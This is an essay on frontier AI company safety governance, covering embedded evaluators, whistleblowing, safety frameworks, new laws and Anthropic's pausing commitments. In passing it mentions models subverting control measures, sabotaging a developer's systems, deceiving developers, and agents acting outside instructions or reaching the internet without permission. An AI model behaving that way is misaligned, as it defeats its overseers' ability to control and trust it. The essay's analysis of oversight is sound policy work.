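Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, but Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious limit because the public has few other ways to learn about those models.

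Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will investigate whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them under control, including during internal deployment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes an unusual condition on interviews. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse lightly. But an employee's account of something that left no written record could still remain private.

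In one of the other two assessments, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, choosing its own priorities within that run. In the other, Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work and that it would be generous to count it as an audit.

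Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

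As written, Anthropic's terms are clearly better. The best evidence of what an outsider can achieve at Anthropic comes from work METR did before those terms took effect. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The team reviewed internal performance data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis.

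METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, so readers can't check most of the assessment's reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. For this assessment, it could remove anything non-public, a much broader right than it had under the terms it announced in October.

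Although Anthropic controlled the evidence, METR published a conclusion that was inconvenient for the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A month before the October terms, Gyges argued that METR can't be a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The terms don't fix the problem of authority. Anthropic could end METR's access and mainly damage its own reputation, whereas a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. METR itself also discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees.

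Another problem is that some developers pay their own evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Evaluators' publication rights also vary. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that both companies wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work.

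### Whistleblower policies and the OpenAI dismissals

Whistleblower policies, which GovAI's survey didn't cover, are still far from universal. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute advised Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to establish and publicise such policies.

A dispute at OpenAI shows that a written policy can leave important questions unsettled. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company had told him the problem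 was how he communicated with it. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages. Someone can mishandle confidential information while raising a legitimate safety concern. The three said in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, this matters for OpenAI's embedded evaluators, who arrived a few weeks later and rely on employees' willingness to talk to them.

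California's SB 53 offers only partial protection in such cases. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law doesn't list private evaluators such as METR as protected recipients, so an employee who reports a concern directly to one may have to rely on other laws.

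### Risk assessment before internal use

Treating internal deployments like external ones was among the least popular practices in the 2023 survey, but companies were paying it more attention by 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that DeepMind added internal deployment to its safety framework and that Z.ai takes some measures against threats from it.

The most specific evidence comes from OpenAI, which told the institute that outsiders finished testing only after some period of broad internal use. This order does little harm for a risk such as helping customers build weapons, because customers don't have the model yet. It makes much less sense for the risk that the model will sabotage the company's own systems, which it can access from the first day of internal use.

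### Incident reports and notice to governments

Lab staff in the 2023 survey were lukewarm about notifying governments before deployment, while experts in the 2024 survey rated incident reporting above every other measure. Companies now publish some incident reports voluntarily. OpenAI, for example, regularly reports how it has disrupted malicious uses of its systems. Those reports mostly cover other people's misconduct, which is easier for a company to disclose than its own mistakes. The institute also wants OpenAI to commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold.

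According to Sizov, cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions had come to light every week or two since late August 2026. Companies can report only the incidents they notice, so the effectiveness of a reporting duty depends on how well they monitor their systems.

Notice before release would also give officials time to object. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. Earlier notice might have moved that dispute to before the launch, but it would also have given the government more power to delay a product.

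### Published safety frameworks

The safety frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025 differ a great deal in content, as METR's comparison shows.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
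| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| A commitment to draw out a model's full abilities when testing it | 7 |

A company can have a framework without saying what would make it stop, and a company that does specify those conditions can later change them. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation, so the two companies' commitments on AI propaganda are quite different. Several companies have also weakened their pledges to pause.

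The 2023 survey didn't mention safety frameworks, so it can't be the reason they spread. METR's proposal is a more plausible influence. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit, but OpenAI (2025) cites that framework in its progress report on promises made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The report is fair evidence that OpenAI did what it promised, but not that it did so because of the Seoul promise.

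### Risk officers, board committees and internal audit

There is the least evidence of progress on the chief risk officers, board risk committees and internal audit teams that GovAI recommended. Most of the frameworks that SaferAI assessed scored zero for internal audit. The Future of Life Institute advised DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and said it was unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives.

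OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is close to a board risk committee. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to it. OpenAI also has an internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews and approves the company's accounts of how severe harm could happen. But the institute says OpenAI's leaders can override the group and recommends removing that power. A risk officer or committee is meant to make it harder for a chief executive to approve a dangerous launch alone, and a body that the chief executive can overrule only partly achieves this.

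These practices probably spread slowly because they are dull and take power away from the people who would have to introduce them. A company can get news coverage by announcing a new outside evaluator, but few journalists will write about an internal audit team.

### What has become law

Three sets of rules now cover parts of these recommendations. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act duties it is based on are mandatory. The main requirements of California's SB 53 apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

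| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Published July 2025; the EU can enforce the underlying duties from August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Write one, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office | Publish one and comply with it | Publish one and comply with it |
| Serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 72 hours |

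The laws leave companies a lot of freedom over what their frameworks say. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds, but lets the company choose them. The Code is stricter and requires signatories to use measurable risk tiers, including at least one that "has not been reached by the model" (quoted by METR).

Europe comes closest to requiring outside testing. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for evaluators and found none. California's SB 53 only requires companies to describe how they use third parties.

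California requires more on internal deployment than the survey's lukewarm score might suggest. A large developer's framework must explain how it reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company. The developer must also regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which isn't automatically made public. The Code requires a full risk assessment before a company puts a model on the EU market, which may be months after staff start using it.

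SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. The definition includes a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but it may not cover an agent that reaches the open internet without permission and hurts nobody.

The Code also covers the governance practices that companies have neglected. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, monitoring it, and checking that the risk management system works. The Code gives a risk committee, a chief risk officer and a head of internal audit as examples of who could do this, but a company can comply without creating any of them.

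OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the AI Act, but has to show its compliance another way.

### Scoring companies against their own promises

Some watchdogs check whether companies have kept their own promises, which avoids arguments about what companies should do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores companies with a rubric based on eight promises. Seven companies made them in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%.

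The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, built its Seoul Tracker around the companies' promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Publication is much easier to check than most scorecard items, because it only requires looking for the framework on the company's website. Judging whether the framework's contents match what the company promised takes more interpretation.

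In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still telling Z.ai, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to publish a full framework, as outside experts recommend. Z.ai and Mistral had also broken a promise, because both had signed the Seoul commitments, Z.ai under its earlier name, Zhipu. They can't reply that this standard is too high, since they accepted it themselves. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never signed. Mistral may still be meeting its duties under the EU Code, which lets signatories give their full framework to the AI Office without publishing it.

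A company can get a clean record on a checklist of this kind by promising nothing, which is why DeepSeek can't fail the Seoul Tracker. A company can also rewrite a promise before it comes due, and a tracker that covers only the current wording won't show the change. Promise-based checklists therefore work best alongside ratings such as the institute's, which can be lower for a company that never made a commitment.

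The same practice can also satisfy one commitment but not another. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's pilot plausibly satisfies that pledge. He also thinks it doesn't meet Altman's promise of employee-like access, and Transluce's description of its own terms supports him. OpenAI says it will deepen the arrangement over time, so anyone tracking Altman's promise would have to decide how long to wait before marking it as broken.

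## What one company can do alone and what needs others

Companies that reject a recommendation often say that following it would make them fall behind. This is a good reason to reject some recommendations but not others. The table sorts a few recommendations by the main obstacle to adopting them.

| Group | Examples | Why they belong there |
|---|---|---|
| Some company already does it | Testing for dangerous capabilities; evaluators working inside the company; an executive responsible for the safety framework | Anthropic does all of these |
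| One company could afford it | Board approval for the most capable models; datacentres ready for extreme security; a two-week wait before using a new model for AI research | The cost is money, staff time or a few weeks |
| It works only if competitors act too | A pause of a year or more; doing all research under extreme security | Rivals would overtake a company that did it alone |
| Nobody can do it yet | Keeping out the most capable state attackers; measuring reliably whether a model has become too dangerous | The methods don't exist |

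Whether a company can adopt a practice alone often depends on how far it would have to go. Preparing a datacentre for extreme security costs money, but working under extreme security could slow all of a company's research. A two-week wait is much easier to accept than a one-year pause. Nobody can judge whether advice such as "improve security" or "slow down" is realistic without knowing how much security or delay the adviser wants.

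### Copying what other companies already do

The best evidence that a practice is feasible is that a company already follows it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that a company would score 51% on SaferAI's checklist if it copied whichever of the twelve published frameworks was best on each criterion. Anthropic, the highest-scoring company, scored 34%.

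| Branch | Median company | Anthropic | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 26% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 21% | 28% |
| **Overall** | 18% | 34% | 51% |

The gap is largest in governance, where competition least justifies it. An internal audit team costs some money and takes some power from the chief executive, but it doesn't stop a company from training its next model. Only Anthropic documents a position similar to an executive risk officer. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models.

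Copying helps much less with risk analysis, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to tell when a model is near that limit. The combined score for risk analysis is only 28%, which OpenAI reaches by itself. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, but researchers may still have to develop methods for analysing frontier AI risks.

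The 51% measures what companies have promised, which may be more than they could carry out. Nobody has tested whether one company could manage all of the practices at once, and Stelling and colleagues did not examine the effects of competition. Still, a company that scores 18% can't say that everything it lacks is impractical, because its peers have committed to much of it.

### What a company could afford alone

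Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, suggested two further commitments for Anthropic, neither of which depends on what its rivals do. The company could promise a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, and it could require its board to approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability. They thought these commitments would be a fairly small burden and would make the company meaningfully more accountable.

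The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely, and this step probably belongs in the same group. The company would lose some weeks of internal use, which matters when its models speed up its research, but it would lose much more by stopping work on the next model.

A company can also pause briefly on its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to Sam Altman, the attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and said that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative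 controls. An emergency pause like OpenAI's gives outsiders no way to predict when a company would pause again.

### The price of extreme security

In his 2024 list, Zach Stein-Perlman asked companies for "extreme security optionality", the ability to put extreme security in place quickly, for example within three months. He meant security that could defeat top-priority operations by the most capable states. He did not ask companies to adopt it immediately, because it would be costly and wasn't yet necessary.

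The option is worth having only if a company could bear to use it. As an illustration, Stein-Perlman suggested a reasonable maximum of $10 billion to put the security in place, $10 billion a year to run it, and a 75% slowdown in research. A company that could become secure only by practically ending its research would not meet his standard.

Money is the easier part of extreme security. Three years would cost $40 billion, including $20 billion in the first year. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Three years would therefore use about half of that sum, which is a lot to spend but not obviously impossible.

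The slowdown is much harder to accept. A company working at a quarter of its normal speed makes three months of progress in a year. If a rival continues at full speed, the company loses nine months of its lead every year:

time until the rival catches up = lead ÷ 0.75

Ryan Greenblatt's plan for a company without government help assumes a lead of two to nine months. A nine-month lead would last a year under these conditions, and a two-month lead less than three months. If every leading company slowed down equally, none would lose its place.

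One company could therefore prepare for extreme security alone, but would probably need others to sustain it. Stein-Perlman reached a similar conclusion in 2025, after several companies had said that their models might help people make biological weapons. He thought that being sure of safety would require level 5, the highest on RAND's scale. But he wrote that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt it alone, partly because less careful companies would rush ahead. He considered level 3 appropriate for the models of the time.

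He also suggested that if the highest level of security was too expensive, a company could keep its security substantially better than its rivals', prepare to prove this, say publicly that the industry's security is bad because companies are rushing, and try to coordinate with the others. These steps are all affordable, so a company that takes none of them has a weak claim that competition prevents it from being secure.

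### What nobody can do yet

A company may be unable to reach Level 5 however much it spends. In announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) quoted RAND's judgement that this level is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. If a checklist marks a company down for lacking it today, the lower score reflects the state of the art as much as the company's own practice.

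Measurement is a less obvious case. Nearly all the experts in the 2024 effectiveness survey thought it was technically feasible for a third party to set limits that trigger a halt. Stopping is easy, but it can be very hard to tell when a model has crossed the limit. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests are no longer strong evidence that the risk is low, but they don't show that it is high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

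The 2023 respondents strongly supported a rule to pause "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected", but the rule depends on a measurement that may not exist. Anthropic says it took precautions anyway when it was unsure. That is reasonable for one company, but it gives the company little evidence to persuade anyone else.

Companies can misuse this category by calling a practice impossible when they have not paid for the research. Security against state attackers, for example, will stay impossible for longer if nobody builds the datacentres for it. A company that puts a practice in this category should be able to point to work that would make it possible. Anthropic has promised "moonshot" research on unprecedented levels of security, so graders could at least check how much it spends and whether the research produces results.

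### Racing, antitrust and liability

Participants in the workshop held alongside GovAI's 2023 survey named racing, antitrust law and legal liability as obstacles to better practice. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, because the world lacks them.

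Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they slowed down together. If the comparison holds, a promise to pause when everyone else does would be worth little, since each company would gain by breaking it.

The companies describe a milder problem. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option to slow or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But they would slow or pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together on identical, verifiable terms, and none has committed to do so first. If they mean this, they face what game theorists call an assurance problem, in which each player would cooperate if confident that the others would. Inspections might solve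 that problem without heavy penalties.

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). He said Dario Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. If even one major company would rather race, an agreement would need penalties as well as inspections.

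Antitrust law is an obstacle to coordination because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products can look like a cartel, even if its purpose is safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) divides its proposals by how much cooperation they need. Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, though Amodei says that some useful forms of this coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Agreement with authoritarian governments would come last, if it proved possible.

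If a law binds every company, they don't need a private agreement. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation, although the group's earlier scenario put international coordination first. Domestic rules would not restrain foreign rivals, but an American company would no longer have to worry about its American ones.

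*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) shows what a scheme between companies might look like:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the discovery and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the capabilities and put safety precautions in place.
5. The developers resume once they reach certain safety thresholds.

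The third step removes part of the penalty for honest testing, because when one company finds a danger, its rivals have to stop too. A company that would have to stop alone has a reason not to look very hard. But the scheme requires companies to tell each other about dangerous discoveries, and notifying other labs before deployment was the least popular practice in the 2023 survey. A company that is behind also has reason to doubt that the leader's discovery is real, and the leader has reason to doubt that the others have stopped.

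Liability mostly affects what companies write down. A precise promise is easier to enforce, and an internal document that describes a danger can help someone who later sues. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under California's SB 53. The law's maximum fine of $1 million per violation does little to explain why a company that can raise $81 billion makes vague promises. Lawsuits over serious harm could cost much more, and the company would face them whatever its rivals did.

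### Anthropic's two sets of commitments

By July 2026, four companies had weakened their pledges to pause. Anthropic is the easiest of them to study because it explained its change at length. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect in February 2026, lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, alongside what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| What AI systems could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
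|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its current protections | Argue strongly that users and thieves won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert-backed teams make new types of such weapons | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same argument to a higher standard, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
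| Sabotage an organisation that relies on them | Report on the systems' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk | Argue strongly that the systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate the work of large research teams | Research better security, log critical development work, assess alignment and publish the results | Argue strongly that neither top-tier states, insiders nor the AI itself is likely to cause a catastrophe |

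Anthropic's own plans are mostly activities, such as maintaining, researching and reporting, while its recommendations for the industry are mostly results. A company can complete every activity in the middle column and still have an unsafe model. However, Anthropic also expects to meet its industry recommendations on known weapons and on sabotage.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the split. It said it had put its current protections in place alone, at reasonable cost, but that the stronger safeguards in its old policy might be impossible without collective action. It also said that its evidence of danger was often too ambiguous to persuade others, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It feared that if one developer paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace, though it admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. It could have kept the old structure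 by defining the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

The old pledge was less firm than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Both versions started from strong safeguards and let Anthropic lower them, whereas under the new version Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead.

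This matters mainly because companies rarely know exactly what their rivals are doing, and without that knowledge they fall back on their default. Anthropic used to need a reason to do less, but under its new policy it needs a reason to do more.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines "highly capable" very strictly. Models qualify only if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than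 five times the cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, probably because of automation.

Neither promise to delay applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably the most dangerous situation. The promises therefore mainly cover the cases in which delaying is easiest.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the weakened pledges a "moving goalpost" and argued that they had undermined safety frameworks generally. Stelling and colleagues explain how standards could fall this way across the whole industry, because several companies measure their risk relative to competitors. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would barely reduce the danger because the other four would remain, so if all five reason this way, none of the models is withdrawn.

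Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) deals with part of this objection. For each threat, the company estimates how much risk its models add to the risk from other developers, and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. Carelessness by rivals doesn't lower the second estimate. In February, Anthropic judged the risks from each of its priority threats to be low. A harder test will come if it ever reports that the industry-wide risk is unacceptable and continues anyway, as its new policy would allow.

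Williams and Freund ended up fairly sympathetic to the change because they preferred an honest policy to a pledge Anthropic would probably not have kept. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own pledges without publishing anything in return. The honesty is an improvement, but it would be worth more if Anthropic had also committed to the inexpensive measures Williams and Freund suggested, which it could adopt whatever its competitors do.

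### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees off teams that make its models more capable. Ortutay reports that no specific incident prompted the decision.

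Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks, though they think their model slightly understates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the delayed training run can presumably use any improvements it produces.

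They expected more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a significantly better model to make future models more capable. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
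| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians come from very wide ranges, and the forecasters assumed that the wait would apply throughout the period of rapid progress. For the longer wait, they also generously assumed that it would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. They favour pausing AI research as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown, so they are comparing Anthropic's steps with something much larger.

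Their estimate for the training delay also leaves out the delay's main purpose. If 100 people work on safety instead of capabilities for six weeks, they do about 12 person-years of safety work. That work could be valuable even if the delay barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. Its value will depend on what those people produce, which outsiders may be able to judge when Anthropic publishes its next assessments.

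The delay shows that a leading company can postpone a major training run without waiting for its rivals, even shortly after selling shares to the public. It is weak evidence that the same company could stop for a year. Amodei still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

### Comparing real companies with an ideal

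In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised what he called the "nirvana" approach to public policy. People who take this approach compare an existing institution with an ideal one and conclude that the existing one needs fixing because it falls short. Demsetz thought they should compare the institution with alternatives that could exist.

A company could make the same complaint about its scores. No company has scored 100% on SaferAI's checklist, and one that met every recommendation alone might be overtaken by one that met none, so the alternative to a flawed leader could be a worse one.

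It is fair to call a standard unrealistic if it asks one company to stop development for years or keep out every state attacker. But SaferAI's combined score of 51% includes only commitments that real companies have made, so a company that scores well below that is falling short of commitments its peers have already made.

Demsetz's standard applies to the companies' arguments too. Anthropic concluded in its risk report that its continued development passes "a societal cost-benefit test", because developing AI keeps the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. A fair comparison would count what Anthropic has achieved from that position, such as safeguards that rivals copied, and subtract whatever it has done to speed up the race.

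Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also lead a "race to the top" on safety, and that it pushes other companies into both races. Amodei denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says that it works by example, and that other companies become interested in a responsible practice once recruits tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. Mowshowitz finds this effect plausible, but replies that a company can produce it without being in the lead.

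Companies therefore create part of the competition they face. Nobody knows how much slower the others would go if Anthropic had stayed further back. OpenAI and Google would surely still be competing, so Anthropic's share of the blame is limited, but each leading company can say the same about itself. In a September 2026 post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf concluded that the public can't rely on the industry to restrain itself. He noted that Amodei had not been concerned enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

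How a company treats proposed laws is a better test of its sincerity than how fast it moves. A company that says it would accept a safeguard if its rivals had to should support a law requiring it of all of them. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and Anthropic was neutral on the final version. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, now wants mandatory outside testing and a power to block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their capabilities. OpenAI has echoed the calls for guardrails, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). If Congress takes up such a bill, both companies will have to decide whether to support a version that would bind them.
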